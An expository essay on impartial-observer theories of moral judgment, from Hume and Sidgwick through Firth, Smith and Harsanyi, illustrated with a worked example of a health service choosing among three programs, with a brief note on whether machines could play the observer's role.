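# Impartial judgment by sympathy with everyone affected: ideal observers, Harsanyi's impartial observer, and machines

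## The idea of judging by sympathy with everyone affected

Several moral philosophers and economists have proposed that an impartial judgment of a decision is one made by someone who fully understands and sympathizes with everyone the decision affects. The best-known versions of this idea date from the 1950s. The philosopher Roderick Firth described an "ideal observer" who knows all the facts and has no personal stake in them, and the economist John Harsanyi described an observer who chooses between societies as if he might turn out to be any of their members. The philosopher R. M. Hare and the economist Kenneth Arrow later developed closely related ideas.

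Most of these writers wanted to explain what a moral judgment is, but their proposal can also be read as a task with several parts. Someone has to specify what the judge knows and what, if anything, she feels. The judge has to take up the point of view of each stakeholder, meaning anyone whose life goes better or worse depending on the decision. Since one person may gain where another loses, she has to compare what she finds and combine it into a verdict. Then someone has to test the verdict, which is awkward if the judge is also the standard for what counts as right. For most of the idea's history the judge was imaginary. Language models can now answer as a described person might, so it is reasonable to ask whether a machine could do some of her work.

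Why bring in sympathy at all, when impartiality is the goal? Because impartiality on its own is a thin notion. The philosopher Bernard Gert, whose analysis the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) sets out, calls someone impartial toward a group, in a given respect, if which members gain or lose has no influence on what she does in that respect. A father who tosses a coin to decide which of two sons gets an heirloom meets that test. He also acts wrongly if he has already promised it to one of them. Gert's condition concerns only what a judge ignores, and she needs something to attend to as well. The sympathy proposal fills the gap with how each person's life goes. (Whether that covers the promise is less clear. The son's disappointment counts, but the promise as such may not.)

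### Hume's common point of view and Sidgwick's universe

In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume describes sympathy as a mechanism that passes feelings between people, as motion passes between strings wound to the same pitch. We cannot perceive another person's passion directly, so we infer it from its causes or effects, and our idea of it becomes so lively that it turns into the passion itself. Hume says that even before a surgical operation began, the sight of the irons heating and the bandages laid in order would fill him with pity and terror. Moral approval comes from the same mechanism, since we approve of a character trait because we share in the pleasure it tends to give its owner or other people.

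Hume saw that sympathy is stronger for acquaintances than for strangers and for countrymen than for foreigners, yet people give the same approval to the same qualities "in China as in England". He explains this by saying that they correct for distance. A diligent servant may stir warmer feelings than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, but we don't conclude that the servant has the more praiseworthy character, because we know Brutus would stir stronger feelings if we were equally close to him. We make this correction for a practical reason. If each of us judged only from our own position, we could hardly talk to one another about character, so we settle on "some common point of view" from which a person's character looks the same to everybody.

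This sounds much like impartial sympathy with everyone, and Firth was among those who read Hume as an early ideal observer theorist. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, argues that this reading is wrong. From Hume's viewpoint, we sympathize only with a "narrow circle", the person being judged and those who deal with him, and leave out remote effects on everyone else. An all-knowing observer would also defeat the purpose of a common viewpoint, which is to give people a shared standard. People who disagree about the distant effects of someone's character would also disagree about what such an observer would feel.

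The text seems to support Sayre-McCord, and Hume's view differs from the modern proposal in two further ways. First, Hume judges characters, and actions only as signs of character, whereas a government or a hospital wants to rank outcomes. Second, someone can expect others to agree with a judgment without having equal concern for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an elitist could sincerely believe that anyone who took up the common point of view would agree that the powerful deserve more rights than ordinary people.

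The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argues for equal concern in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907). He starts from prudence. A sensible person does not care less about a future good merely because it is future, and the good of a life is a whole made up of the goods of its moments. Sidgwick then treats the goods of different individuals as parts of a larger whole. He finds it self-evident that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there is reason to expect more good in one case than in the other. He adds that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, not just at part of it. Together these two principles give his maxim of benevolence, that each of us must regard anyone else's good as much as our own, except where we judge it, impartially, to be smaller, or less certainly knowable or attainable.

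Equal regard is compatible with unequal shares and unequal attention. Jeremy Bentham's formula was that each person is "to count for one, nobody for more than one", and critics had objected that spreading one's help evenly would do less good. Sidgwick replies that the formula only makes the goal precise. One person's happiness counts for as much as another's, if the two are equal in degree. How best to bring happiness about is a separate question, and he thinks most people do best by looking after the few who are close to them. The condition that the two be equal in degree, however, presupposes that someone can tell when two people's happiness is equal.

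Sidgwick's second principle is more open to doubt than his first. Thomas Nagel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grants that everyone's good is equally important from the point of view of the universe, but asks why that point of view should dominate practical reasoning when each of us has our own life to live. This objection is strong when a person is deciding what to do with her evenings, but much weaker when a public body is dividing a budget, because a public body has no life of its own to live.

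Hume bases moral judgment on sympathy but extends it only to a limited circle of people. Sidgwick extends concern to all sentient beings, but he reaches this view by rational intuition and relies little on fellow-feeling. The nearest eighteenth-century attempt to combine sympathy with universal concern is Adam Smith's impartial spectator, a judge we construct in imagination from living among other people.

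### Understanding people and being moved by them

The meaning of "sympathy" has changed since Hume. He used it for catching a feeling from someone else, which is closer to what people now call empathy, a word that dates only from 1909, as Ben-Moshe points out in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*. It helps to distinguish the two. Empathy is understanding what another person's situation is like for that person, whether by imagining it or by inference, and a competent swindler has plenty of it. Sympathy, which the swindler lacks, is being moved by how the person fares, so that their good counts in one's own preferences.

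A person may feel what others feel without having sympathy in this sense. Hume remarks that he may be displeased by a house badly planned for its owner's convenience, yet refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. Such unwillingness need not be a defect in a judge, because her job is to rank the options, not to pay for them.

Harsanyi called his observer "sympathetic but impartial", which suggests that the judge needs a good deal of both sympathy and empathy. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, argues that Harsanyi's observer relies on empathy, in its most intellectual form. Suppose the observer must decide whether it is better to be rich with expensive tastes or poorer with cheap ones. On Harsanyi's account, she does not have to imagine how either life feels. She uses her knowledge of psychological laws to deduce what she would prefer under the influences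 that shaped each person. This kind of empathy does not imply benevolence, and a historian can use it for purposes of his own. On Mongin's reading, the only part of sympathy that remains is a rule that other writers call the acceptance principle: when the observer imagines being a certain person, she ranks the outcomes as that person ranks them.

If Mongin is right, a judge with no feelings could make these judgments, provided she knew enough psychology, though Harsanyi conceded that nobody does. But the acceptance principle requires only that she rank Ben's outcomes as Ben does and Ana's as Ana does. It leaves open how much Ben's good should count against Ana's. Giving them equal weight is a further commitment, which she must base on something other than her understanding of them.

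### What an observer is for

If we had a full description of the judge, we could make three quite different claims about her reactions, which people often conflate.

- Her approval *makes* an act right. There is no rightness beforehand for her to find.
- Her approval is *evidence* that an act is right. She is a good detector of something that would be there without her.
- Imitating her is a *procedure*, a method people should follow when they have to decide.

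Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, reserves the name "ideal observer theory" for the claim that an ideal observer's approval makes acts right. Firth's version of this claim is an analysis of what moral words mean, while Richard Brandt's, as Ben-Moshe reads him, is mainly a standard for telling correct moral judgments from incorrect ones. Sidgwick does not hold this kind of theory, because his "point of view of the Universe" is more or less a figure of speech for a principle he thinks true in its own right.

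The differences matter most when something goes wrong, as when two observers who have every perfection on the list disagree about which program a health service should fund. If approval makes acts right, neither observer has missed anything, and either rightness varies with the observer or the case has no right answer. If approval is only evidence of rightness, at least one observer is mistaken, and the list of perfections was too short to guarantee accuracy. For someone who only wanted a procedure, the disagreement is a practical problem, and the main question is whether people decide better with this method than with another.

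Much of the criticism of ideal observers is about the procedure. Critics say the standard is useless to us because no human being can know everything or feel everyone's situation at once. Kawall replies that a theory about what makes acts right does not oblige anyone to imitate the observer. We only need to predict her reaction, just as we can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation, and it doesn't matter how we arrive at the prediction. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman recommends talking to other people, because nobody sees all of their own biases, and Kawall welcomes this advice.

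This reply works well for easy cases, such as Kawall's own example of torture, which we can be confident the observer would disapprove of. It is weaker when helping one person means failing another, because predicting the observer's reaction then requires knowing how she weighs gains against losses, which is usually what is in dispute. Kawall fairly points out that every moral theory has hard cases, but those are the cases for which we would want such a judge.

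### Putting numbers on a case

Suppose a health service can fund only one of three programs, X, Y or Z, and the choice affects three people. Ana is well off and stands to gain or lose a lot. Ben is chronically ill, and none of the programs would help him much. Chidi is nearly as badly off as Ben and would do best under Y.

To compare the programs, the judge needs a measure of how each person fares, which economists call utility. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, use the word for an indicator of a person's well-being, so if Ana does better under X than under Y, X gets the higher number. Utility is ordinal when only the order of the numbers is meaningful, so that 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 carry the same information. With cardinal utility, the gaps between one person's numbers are meaningful too, so we can ask whether the step from Z to Y is bigger for Ana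 than the step from Y to X.

We can measure the gaps with gambles. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014) defines the expected utility of a gamble as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A gamble with an even chance of a utility of 10 or 4 has an expected utility of 7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to work out a person's utilities from their choices between gambles. We can give Ana's best program, X, the value 1 and her worst, Z, the value 0. If she is indifferent between having Y for certain and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of X and a 0.4 chance of Z, then Y is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 to her.

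Doing the same for Ben and Chidi gives the left half of the table. The right half shows how well each person's life would really go, on one scale for all three. The service cannot learn these figures from those gambles, but suppose they are true.

| | Own scale: X | Y | Z | Common scale: X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
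| Chidi | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |

The common scale allows two kinds of comparison between people. A level comparison is a claim that one person is better off than another. Under X, for example, Ana at 15 is better off than Ben at 2. A unit comparison is a claim that one person gains more than another loses. For example, if the service switches from Z to X, Ana gains 5 and Ben loses 1.

A judge can know how people's gains and losses compare without knowing who is better off, and the reverse. Adding 20 to each of Ben's three figures on the common scale makes him better off than Ana under every program, but the switch from Z to X still lowers his welfare by exactly 1. The kind of comparison the judge needs depends on how she means to combine the figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that a rule that adds up welfare can work with unit comparisons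 alone, and a rule based on the welfare of the worst-off person can work with level comparisons alone. The own-scale figures support neither kind of comparison. Ana under X and Ben under Z both score 1 on their own scales, though on the common scale she is at 15 and he is at 3.

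## The ideal observer of Firth and its rivals

Firth introduced his ideal observer in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) as part of a definition of moral words. According to the formula that Ben-Moshe quotes, calling an act right means saying that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Such a claim can be true even if no ideal observer exists, just as sugar is soluble even if no one puts it in water.

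Firth wanted the definition to be "absolutist", meaning that it contains no words like "I" or "my", whose reference changes with the speaker (Campbell 2018, *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*). Under this definition, if one person calls a funding decision right and another denies it, they contradict each other, because both are talking about the same observers. If each meant only "I approve" or "I don't", both could be telling the truth.

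People who condemn an act are rarely thinking about observers, but a correct analysis of a belief need not be something the believer has in mind. C. D. Broad had already made this point in *Some Reflections on Moral-Sense Theories in Ethics* (1944), on behalf of a related theory on which an act is right if any normal person who contemplated it would feel moral approval. He noted that nearly everyone believes that breaking promises tends to be wrong, although they disagree about what wrongness is.

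### The traits and the faults they remove

Firth derived the observer's traits from the reasons we distrust some moral judges, including ourselves. We judge badly when we don't know the facts, so the observer is omniscient, but only about non-moral facts, such as how many patients a program would reach. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, describes these as facts that someone can know without thereby knowing their moral status. If the observer also knew which acts are right, Firth would be saying that right acts are those approved by someone who knows which acts are right, and we would learn nothing.

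We also judge badly when we know a fact but cannot picture it. Firth therefore gives his ideal observer omnipercipience, the power to imagine every actual fact and the consequences of every possible act, all at once and as vividly as if perceiving them. He cites moralists who blame our neglect of strangers on our inability to imagine their joys and sorrows as clearly as those of our siblings. Campbell distinguishes picturing a crowded hospital ward from grasping what it is like to be a patient there, and only the second ability seems to matter much for moral understanding.

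Two more traits deal with bias. The observer is disinterested, or "entirely lacking in particular interests", and dispassionate, or "incapable of experiencing any emotions at all" (Firth, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Being disinterested stops her from favoring a program because she owns shares in the company that runs it. Being dispassionate stops her from holding a grudge against a patient who was rude to her. She is also consistent, presumably because a judge who treats like cases differently is responding to something other than the case. Richard Brandt, who debated the theory with Firth in the 1950s, thought it had the merit of explaining why we value advice from knowledgeable, impartial and consistent people.

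In all other respects the observer is a normal human being. Firth thought any plausible description of her would be "a partial description of God", but he still gave her a human psychology.

### How much she has to know

Firth makes the ideal observer omniscient, even though most facts have no bearing on most cases, because he argues that we cannot say which facts are relevant without mentioning her. On his theory, a fact is irrelevant to an act if her reaction would be the same whether or not she knew it, so it would be circular to define her as someone who knows all the relevant facts.

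Brandt thought he could avoid this problem. His observer is disinterested, dispassionate and otherwise normal, and she needs to know only the relevant facts, which are those that would change her reaction if she were vividly aware of them. Firth's counterexample is an observer who knows that a man and a woman are not married, but not that they are engaged. If she then learns that the man has married someone else, her reaction stays the same, because she doesn't know that he had promised to marry the first woman. By Brandt's test his marriage is irrelevant, although it breaks the promise.

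Campbell repairs the test by removing the facts in every possible order. For each order, the observer starts with all the facts and loses them one at a time. A fact is relevant if removing it changes her reaction in at least one order. In Firth's example, removing the marriage while she still knows about the engagement changes her reaction, so the marriage is relevant after all.

The repair also works when either of two facts would be sufficient on its own. Campbell imagines a husband who gives his wife lilies, which make her smile and also make her laugh. Either effect is enough to make the observer want him to give them, so that desire changes only once both effects are taken away. Since either effect can be the second one removed, both are relevant.

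This seems to meet Firth's objection. The test probably counts too many facts as relevant, since a fact passes even if it would sway only a half-informed observer, but that does no harm if she ends up knowing the rest as well. The test is no use as a shortcut, because we would need to know her reactions to find out what to tell her, and even ten facts can be presented in more than three and a half million orders. Campbell offers it only to show that we can define relevance without circularity.

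### A judge without feelings

An observer with these traits understands everyone, holds no grudges, and has no stake in the outcome. It is less clear why she would react at all. Omnipercipience gives her a great deal of empathy, but nothing on Firth's list gives her sympathy, in the sense of wishing people well.

Firth considered making the ideal observer loving and compassionate, and decided against it. He didn't think adding these virtues would be a logical mistake, but he thought they are valuable in a judge because of the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, which the observer already has. Readers have often missed that he left them out. R. M. Hare, whose own version of the judge is an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge, described the ideal observer as "equally benevolent" to everyone and cited Firth as the source.

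Firth's argument is at best half right. A compassionate doctor may notice things that a colder one misses, and that is a difference in knowledge. But suppose two judges both know exactly how much pain Ben is in, and neither has anything to gain. One wants the pain to stop and the other doesn't care. Knowledge and disinterestedness cannot explain this difference.

That leaves the condition that the observer is otherwise normal, since normal people mostly prefer others to be happy. Richard Henson objected in 1956 that he saw no reason to suppose Firth's observer would approve of people's being happy. Campbell adds that some people enjoy the misery of others and psychopaths are indifferent to it, and that if some accident wiped out everyone else, they would be the normal ones. We could stipulate that "normal" refers to people as they are now, but then what is valuable depends on how we happen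 to have turned out. David Lewis, who accepted a theory of this kind, admitted that this was disturbing. We might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, and we would have used the word "value" just as we do today.

Broad had seen a related difficulty. If being normal includes a disposition to approve of keeping promises, then it is true by definition that any normal person will approve of it. He did not think this made the claim empty. We partly define pure water by its boiling point, so it can be true by definition that pure water boils at 100 °C under normal pressure, but the definition is useful only because many other properties of water regularly accompany that boiling point. Similarly, Broad argued, people who lack the usual moral feelings tend to be unusual in many other ways, so in practice it makes little difference how we define normality. This is a sensible point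 about human beings, but it offers little support to Firth, because we have no comparable body of facts about an omniscient being without emotions.

The natural remedy is to give the observer some concern for people. Brandt's later work discusses a second version of the theory that adds "benevolent" to Firth's list, and Campbell builds his whole account on this trait. His observer cares impartially, and for its own sake, about the welfare of conscious creatures. He argues that an observer with this concern does not need omnipercipience. His example is a friend who loathes beetroot chips and may never have imagined enjoying one, but who buys them for Campbell because he cares about Campbell and knows that Campbell likes them.

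This observer needs facts about how people fare, much as Harsanyi's observer does on Mongin's account, but she also wants people to fare well. Campbell assumes that a completed neuroscience could in principle supply these facts. That is a large assumption, because the observer would need to know how much better off the chips make him and how that compares with what someone else would have to give up.

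### Smith's third person

Adam Smith's impartial spectator has feelings. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith says that a spectator judges another person's feeling by imagining himself in that person's situation. He approves of the feeling if it matches what he comes to feel himself, and disapproves if it doesn't. For example, we share a patient's anger about a botched operation, but not equally strong anger about a ten-minute wait.

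In Smith's account, we judge the people around us, find that they judge us too, and learn to see our conduct through their eyes. But real bystanders are often badly informed or have something at stake. Because we want to deserve praise, not just get it, we begin to imagine a bystander who is better informed and fairer. When our interests conflict with someone else's, we try to view both "from the place and with the eyes of a third person" who has no connection with either of us. Smith gives this spectator sufficient knowledge, impartiality and sympathy, but not benevolence. On Campbell's reading, benevolence is unnecessary because a spectator who imagines being treated kindly will be pleased by kindness anyway.

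Ben-Moshe calls this a "modest" ideal observer theory. People can develop the spectator's point of view from abilities they already have, so they have a better idea of how he would react than of how Firth's observer would. A spectator modeled on our neighbors might share their prejudices, so Ben-Moshe distinguishes two stages. In the first, a society has its own spectator, who applies its standards fairly but may not question them. Among slaveholders, he might weigh the interests of slaveholders and ignore those of slaves. In the second, a universal spectator takes in the perspective of everyone affected. He rules out practices such as slavery but allows local differences of the kind Smith noticed, such as manners that are considered very polite in Russia but would seem barbarous at the French court.

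Ben-Moshe gives a psychological account of how someone gets from one stage to the other. A person learns more about the people his society leaves out, imagines himself in their situation, and eventually imagines being one of them. His example is John Newton, a captain of slave ships who later became an abolitionist. In 1788 Newton wrote that people who excused the trade by claiming that Africans commonly sold their own children were misinformed, and that he had never heard of a case. Ben-Moshe does not claim that Newton reached the universal standpoint, and he grants that not everyone will follow this path. That seems right, since other captains must have seen much the same things and stayed in the trade.

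Smith had good reasons for turning from real bystanders to an imagined one, but an imagined bystander knows only what we think to include, so he can't tell us that we have misunderstood him, as a real one could. The bias that makes our neighbors unreliable can also affect how we imagine an unbiased person, so even someone who accepts Smith's standard has reason to keep asking the neighbors what they think.

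### Building the answer in

We can make Firth's observer compassionate if she seems too cold, and wise if she might still go wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each addition makes her less useful, because people who are not wise themselves have no idea what a wise observer would choose. With enough additions the theory becomes circular, because it defines the ideal observer as one who always judges correctly and a correct judgment as whatever she would judge. The encyclopedia attributes this objection to Broad.

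Jonathan Harrison argued in 1971 that the trouble begins earlier, with how we define the observer. We make her consistent and dispassionate because we already approve of judges like that. If she approved of the wrong things, we would keep changing her definition until she approved of the right ones. Harrison compared this to rigging an election.

Taliaferro notes that this objection conflicts with another common one, that impartiality is not always morally desirable. If philosophers disagree about whether impartiality is good, the theory can hardly be covertly assuming an obvious moral ideal. Campbell replies more directly that he defines benevolence as caring about the welfare of conscious creatures, which uses no moral words and so is not strictly circular. He also presents his theory as a proposal about what we should mean by moral value, not a report of what we already mean, and thinks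 he may use existing moral beliefs to settle roughly what the subject is. For example, an observer who cared only about the number of blades of grass in Mongolia would not be a judge of morality.

These replies save the definition from being empty, but they limit how we can use it. If we design an observer who cares about welfare and nothing else, we can't cite her verdicts as evidence that nothing else matters. She would object to the father's breaking his promise about the heirloom only if it left someone worse off, but because we designed her to judge that way, we can't infer from her verdict whether promises matter in themselves.

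Ben-Moshe tries to assume less. He admits that his spectator presupposes a commitment to impartiality, but not any view about how far it extends. Even slaveholders, he says, think that someone who judges a dispute between slaveholders should be impartial. People gradually extend this impartiality to everyone through the process he describes. It is harder to show, from so few assumptions, that they *ought* to extend it to outsiders for whom they feel no sympathy.

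### Knowing what she would feel

Linda Zagzebski, whom Kawall quotes, accepts that we can sometimes imagine being impartial, but she says it is much harder to imagine being omniscient and omnipercipient, let alone how we would react if we were. Margaret Urban Walker asks what would stand out as important to a being who sees everything, and what that has to do with our morality. Sayre-McCord's worry about rival guesses at the observer's feelings is related.

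Cynthia Stark defends Firth by pointing out that he only said what makes moral principles true, and never recommended that people emulate the observer when they reason about particular cases. Her defense fits well with Kawall's reply that we need only predict the observer's reactions.

Kawall considers the possibility that the observer's reaction depends on something we would never think of. Her view of a white lie, for example, might vary with the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. He grants that this is possible, but nobody has given a reason to take it seriously, and most philosophers of knowledge no longer require certainty. The conduct of admirable people is also some evidence against it. Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933, knew a great deal about poverty and does not seem to have let bizarre facts affect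 her decisions. An observer with similar virtues probably wouldn't either. For cases where the relevant facts are out of reach, Kawall distinguishes the right act from the act a person is justified in doing, given what she could know, and makes blame depend on the second.

This is a largely convincing defense of the theory, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to build the observer, as the philosophers who proposed an artificial moral advisor on Firth's model do. A builder has to find out whether her creation reacts as the observer would, without an observer to compare it with. Admirable people can supply some judgments for comparison, but she has to use her own moral views to decide who is admirable. The evidence is also rather coarse. Kawall concedes that from people we don't know personally we mainly learn which kinds of actions and commitments a virtuous observer would approve of.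 Day's life is good evidence that poverty matters, but we can't learn from it how large a gain for Ana would justify a small loss for Ben.

Firth's list may be more useful to a builder as a list of faults to test for. Without knowing the correct verdict, a builder can check whether a system changes its verdict when the patients' names or the wording of the case change. A system that fails such a check falls short of the ideal observer, though one that passes may still disagree with her.

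### When two observers disagree

Suppose two observers have every trait on Firth's list and consider the health service's three programs. One favors X, because Ana would gain so much from it. The other favors Z, because Ben is the worst off of the three and does best under Z. Neither observer is ignorant, biased or inconsistent. Firth's definition refers to what *any* ideal observer would feel, so the claims that X is right and that X is wrong are both false.

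Perhaps ideal observers can't disagree. Taliaferro argued in 1988 that there is no reason to suppose they would. But Firth's traits don't obviously rule out disagreement. Normal people differ in temperament and upbringing, and removing their ignorance and personal interests might not remove every difference in how they weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

Brandt accepted that ideal observers might disagree and defended a relativistic version of the theory, similar to Edvard Westermarck's. Roughly, a theory of this kind defines "right" partly by reference to the speaker. When I call X right, I mean that an ideal observer who was otherwise like me, or like the members of my society, would approve of it. Each speaker's claim can then be true or false even if the observers disagree. But two people with different observers in mind may no longer contradict each other when one says "right"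 and the other says "wrong". Firth had designed his definition to avoid this problem, and *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends his theory on this point. His theory does have this advantage, but preserving disagreement between speakers does not make ideal observers agree.

Thomas Carson suggested an intermediate view, and Ben-Moshe adopts a version of it. On this view, a moral question has an objectively correct answer if all ideal observers would agree about it, and otherwise has none. This seems the most plausible of the three positions. Ideal observers with any ordinary human concern would surely agree in condemning torture for fun. They are much more likely to disagree about X, Y and Z, where no program is cruel and someone loses out whichever one the service picks. The service could settle the disagreement by giving the observers a further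 trait, such as a preference for the largest total gain, but the officials who chose that trait would in effect be choosing the program.

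## Harsanyi's observer, who might turn out to be anyone

Harsanyi tried to work out what an impartial judge would decide without first assuming that she should favor high total welfare or the worst-off. He asked what a rational person would choose if she didn't know whose life she was going to lead. Even a selfish person would then have a reason to care about everyone, since she might be any of them. In *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2018) trace the theory of social welfare under uncertainty to two papers from the 1950s in which Harsanyi applied von Neumann and Morgenstern's new theory of gambles to moral questions.

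### Vickrey's immigrant

The economist William Vickrey had sketched a similar idea in one paragraph in 1945. He imagined someone deciding which economy to join, knowing the incomes in each but facing "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member". In 1960 he compared her to an immigrant who is choosing between countries and can't tell what she will earn in any of them. If her preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, she values each economy x at the average of the utilities she would get from the incomes in it:

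w(x) = (1/n) [u(x₁) + u(x₂) + … + u(xₙ)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the incomes of the n members, and u is her own utility for income.

But u is the immigrant's own utility function, so her ranking depends on her attitude to risk. Suppose half the people in one country earn 100 and the rest earn nothing, while everyone in another earns 40. A cautious immigrant, whose utility is the square root of income, gets an average utility of 5 from the first country and about 6.3 from the second. A bolder one, whose utility equals income, gets 50 and 40. They rank the countries differently, so Vickrey gets a single ranking only by assuming that everyone has the same attitude to risk. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik objected in 1968 that people's attitudes to risk in fact vary, and there is no obvious reason why they shouldn't.

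Mongin's deeper objection is that Vickrey's chooser forgets her income but keeps her tastes, so she is not detached enough from her own point of view to make a moral judgment. In the health service's case, someone with Ana's tastes would ask how much *she* would like Ben's treatment, when she should ask how much it does for Ben. Mongin adds that the flaw is easy to miss when the task is to divide a fixed sum of money. Equal shares then come out best under any utility function on which extra income matters less and less, so it makes no difference whose function we use.

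### From one person's gamble to everyone's average

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, made the argument in two pages, without symbols, and his observer was not clearly different from Vickrey's. Harsanyi (1955) made the important change in a footnote in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, requiring the observer to have an equal chance of acquiring each person's attitudes and tastes along with their circumstances.

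This observer chooses between pairs. The pair (x, j) means being person j in state x, so (Y, Ben) means being Ben, with his illness and his tastes, if the service funds Y. A preference between two such pairs is called an extended preference. Choosing a program now means choosing a lottery over pairs. If the service funds X, the observer has a one-third chance of being each of Ana, Ben and Chidi.

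Harsanyi restated the argument more formally in 1977, and Mongin's reconstruction brings out four assumptions:

- **Expected utility.** The observer's preferences over these lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. There is then a utility function v over pairs, and she values a lottery at the average of v, weighted by the probabilities.
- **Equal chance.** State x is morally better than state y exactly when she prefers an equal chance of being each person in x to an equal chance of being each person in y. This turns a preference about her own prospects into a moral judgment, and gives each person a weight of 1/n.
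- **Acceptance.** When she is certain to be person j, she ranks the options as j does. For a fixed j, v(x, j) is therefore a utility function for j, which we can write as u_j(x). Without this assumption, the numbers would express only the observer's opinion of other people's lives.
- **Uniformity.** All observers have the same extended preferences, so a single v will do for everyone.

Substituting each assumption into the next gives Harsanyi's formula:

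w(x) = (1/n) Σ u_j(x)

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, stress that the adding in Harsanyi's proof comes mainly from expected utility theory, and so from the laws of probability. An expected utility is already a sum over possible outcomes. The proof does little more than make other people's lives the possible outcomes of one person's gamble, so that adding over outcomes becomes adding over people.

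If we drop uniformity, each observer still has an average of this kind, but different observers may have different averages and so rank the programs differently. Mongin thinks we have to drop uniformity because two people can understand two lives equally well and still disagree about which they would rather have.

The observer's extended preferences have to determine how Ana's scale lines up with Ben's, because acceptance leaves this open. On the common scale, the best position is being Ana under X, at 15, and the worst is being Ben under X, at 2. Suppose the observer is indifferent between being Ana under Z for certain and a gamble with an 8/13 chance of being Ana under X and a 5/13 chance of being Ben under X. Being Ana under Z is then worth 8/13 × 15 + 5/13 × 2 = 10. Ana's own choices put Y at 0.6 on her own scale, so by acceptance, being Ana under Y is worth 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13.

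The averages for the three programs are:

- X: (15 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 6.67
- Y: (13 + 2.5 + 4) / 3 = 6.5
- Z: (10 + 3 + 3.4) / 3 = 5.47

So the observer chooses X. Compared with Y, it gives her a one-third chance of gaining 2 units as Ana, a one-third chance of losing 0.5 as Ben and a one-third chance of losing 1 as Chidi. Her choice depends on how she compares the three lives. She takes the distance between the best and worst programs to be 5 units for Ana and 1 unit each for Ben and Chidi. If she put Ana's distance below 3.75 and kept the other two at 1, she would choose Y.

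### Why an equal chance?

Harsanyi held that an impartial judge chooses as if she were completely ignorant of her own position, and that complete ignorance means an equal chance of occupying each one. Mongin points out that these are two separate steps and that neither follows logically. The second is especially weak because it relies on a principle associated with Laplace, that possibilities are equally likely if we know nothing that favors one over another. The familiar difficulty is that the probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. An observer who divided them into being well off and being badly off, instead of by person, would give herself a one-half chance of being Ana.

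In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls also has people choose behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their place in society. He saw no objective grounds for assuming an equal chance of turning out to be anybody, and he did not let the choosers use probabilities at all. Instead, they protect themselves against the worst position they might end up in. Applied to the welfare figures, that reasoning would favor Z, where the lowest figure is 3. (Rawls himself compared positions by their share of things like rights, opportunities and income, and not by welfare.)

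Rawls's conclusion goes further than his objection requires. On a common view of probability, a person's probabilities are just her degrees of confidence, and they can be unequal. Mongin therefore keeps the observer's ignorance and lets her assign whatever probabilities she likes. He infers them by comparing two sets of preferences, one over lotteries that come with stated odds of being each person and one over social states that come with none. If, without stated odds, she trades off Ana's welfare against Ben's as she would if she were half as likely to be Ana as to be Ben, then those are her odds. Her moral ranking becomes

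w_i(x) = Σ p_i(j) u_ij(x)

where p_i(j) is observer i's probability of being person j, and u_ij is j's utility as i assesses it.

In this variant, the observer's own probabilities determine the weights. This fixes a weakness in the original, where we could change a person's weight by stretching their utility scale without violating any of the assumptions. But the weights will usually be unequal, and they may differ from one observer to another. If an observer gives herself a 20 percent chance of being Ana and a 40 percent chance each of being Ben or Chidi, the programs score 5.0, 5.2 and 4.56, so Y wins.

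Mongin grants that some people will find unequal weights unpalatable, but says that there is now at least an argument for them. If we assume equal chances because we think everyone deserves equal treatment, we have put much of the conclusion into the premises.

He is right about the logic, but assuming equal treatment still seems the better choice. The lottery over identities is imaginary, so no fact could make the observer's confidence right or wrong. Her thinking that she was unlikely to be Chidi would also be a poor reason to give his welfare less weight. Anyone who uses Harsanyi's device should probably stipulate equal chances on grounds of fairness, and admit that the argument assumes equal weights rather than proving them.

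### Accidents of birth and chances in life

If two patients need the same kidney machine, a hospital can either give it to the first patient or toss a coin. Harsanyi's observer is indifferent, because she has a one-half chance of getting the machine either way. The economist Peter Diamond, criticizing Harsanyi's related aggregation theorem, argued in 1967 that a fair-minded person might prefer the coin toss because it gives both patients a chance. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a coin toss adds nothing, since "the great lottery of (pre-)life" has already given each child an equal chance of being each individual.

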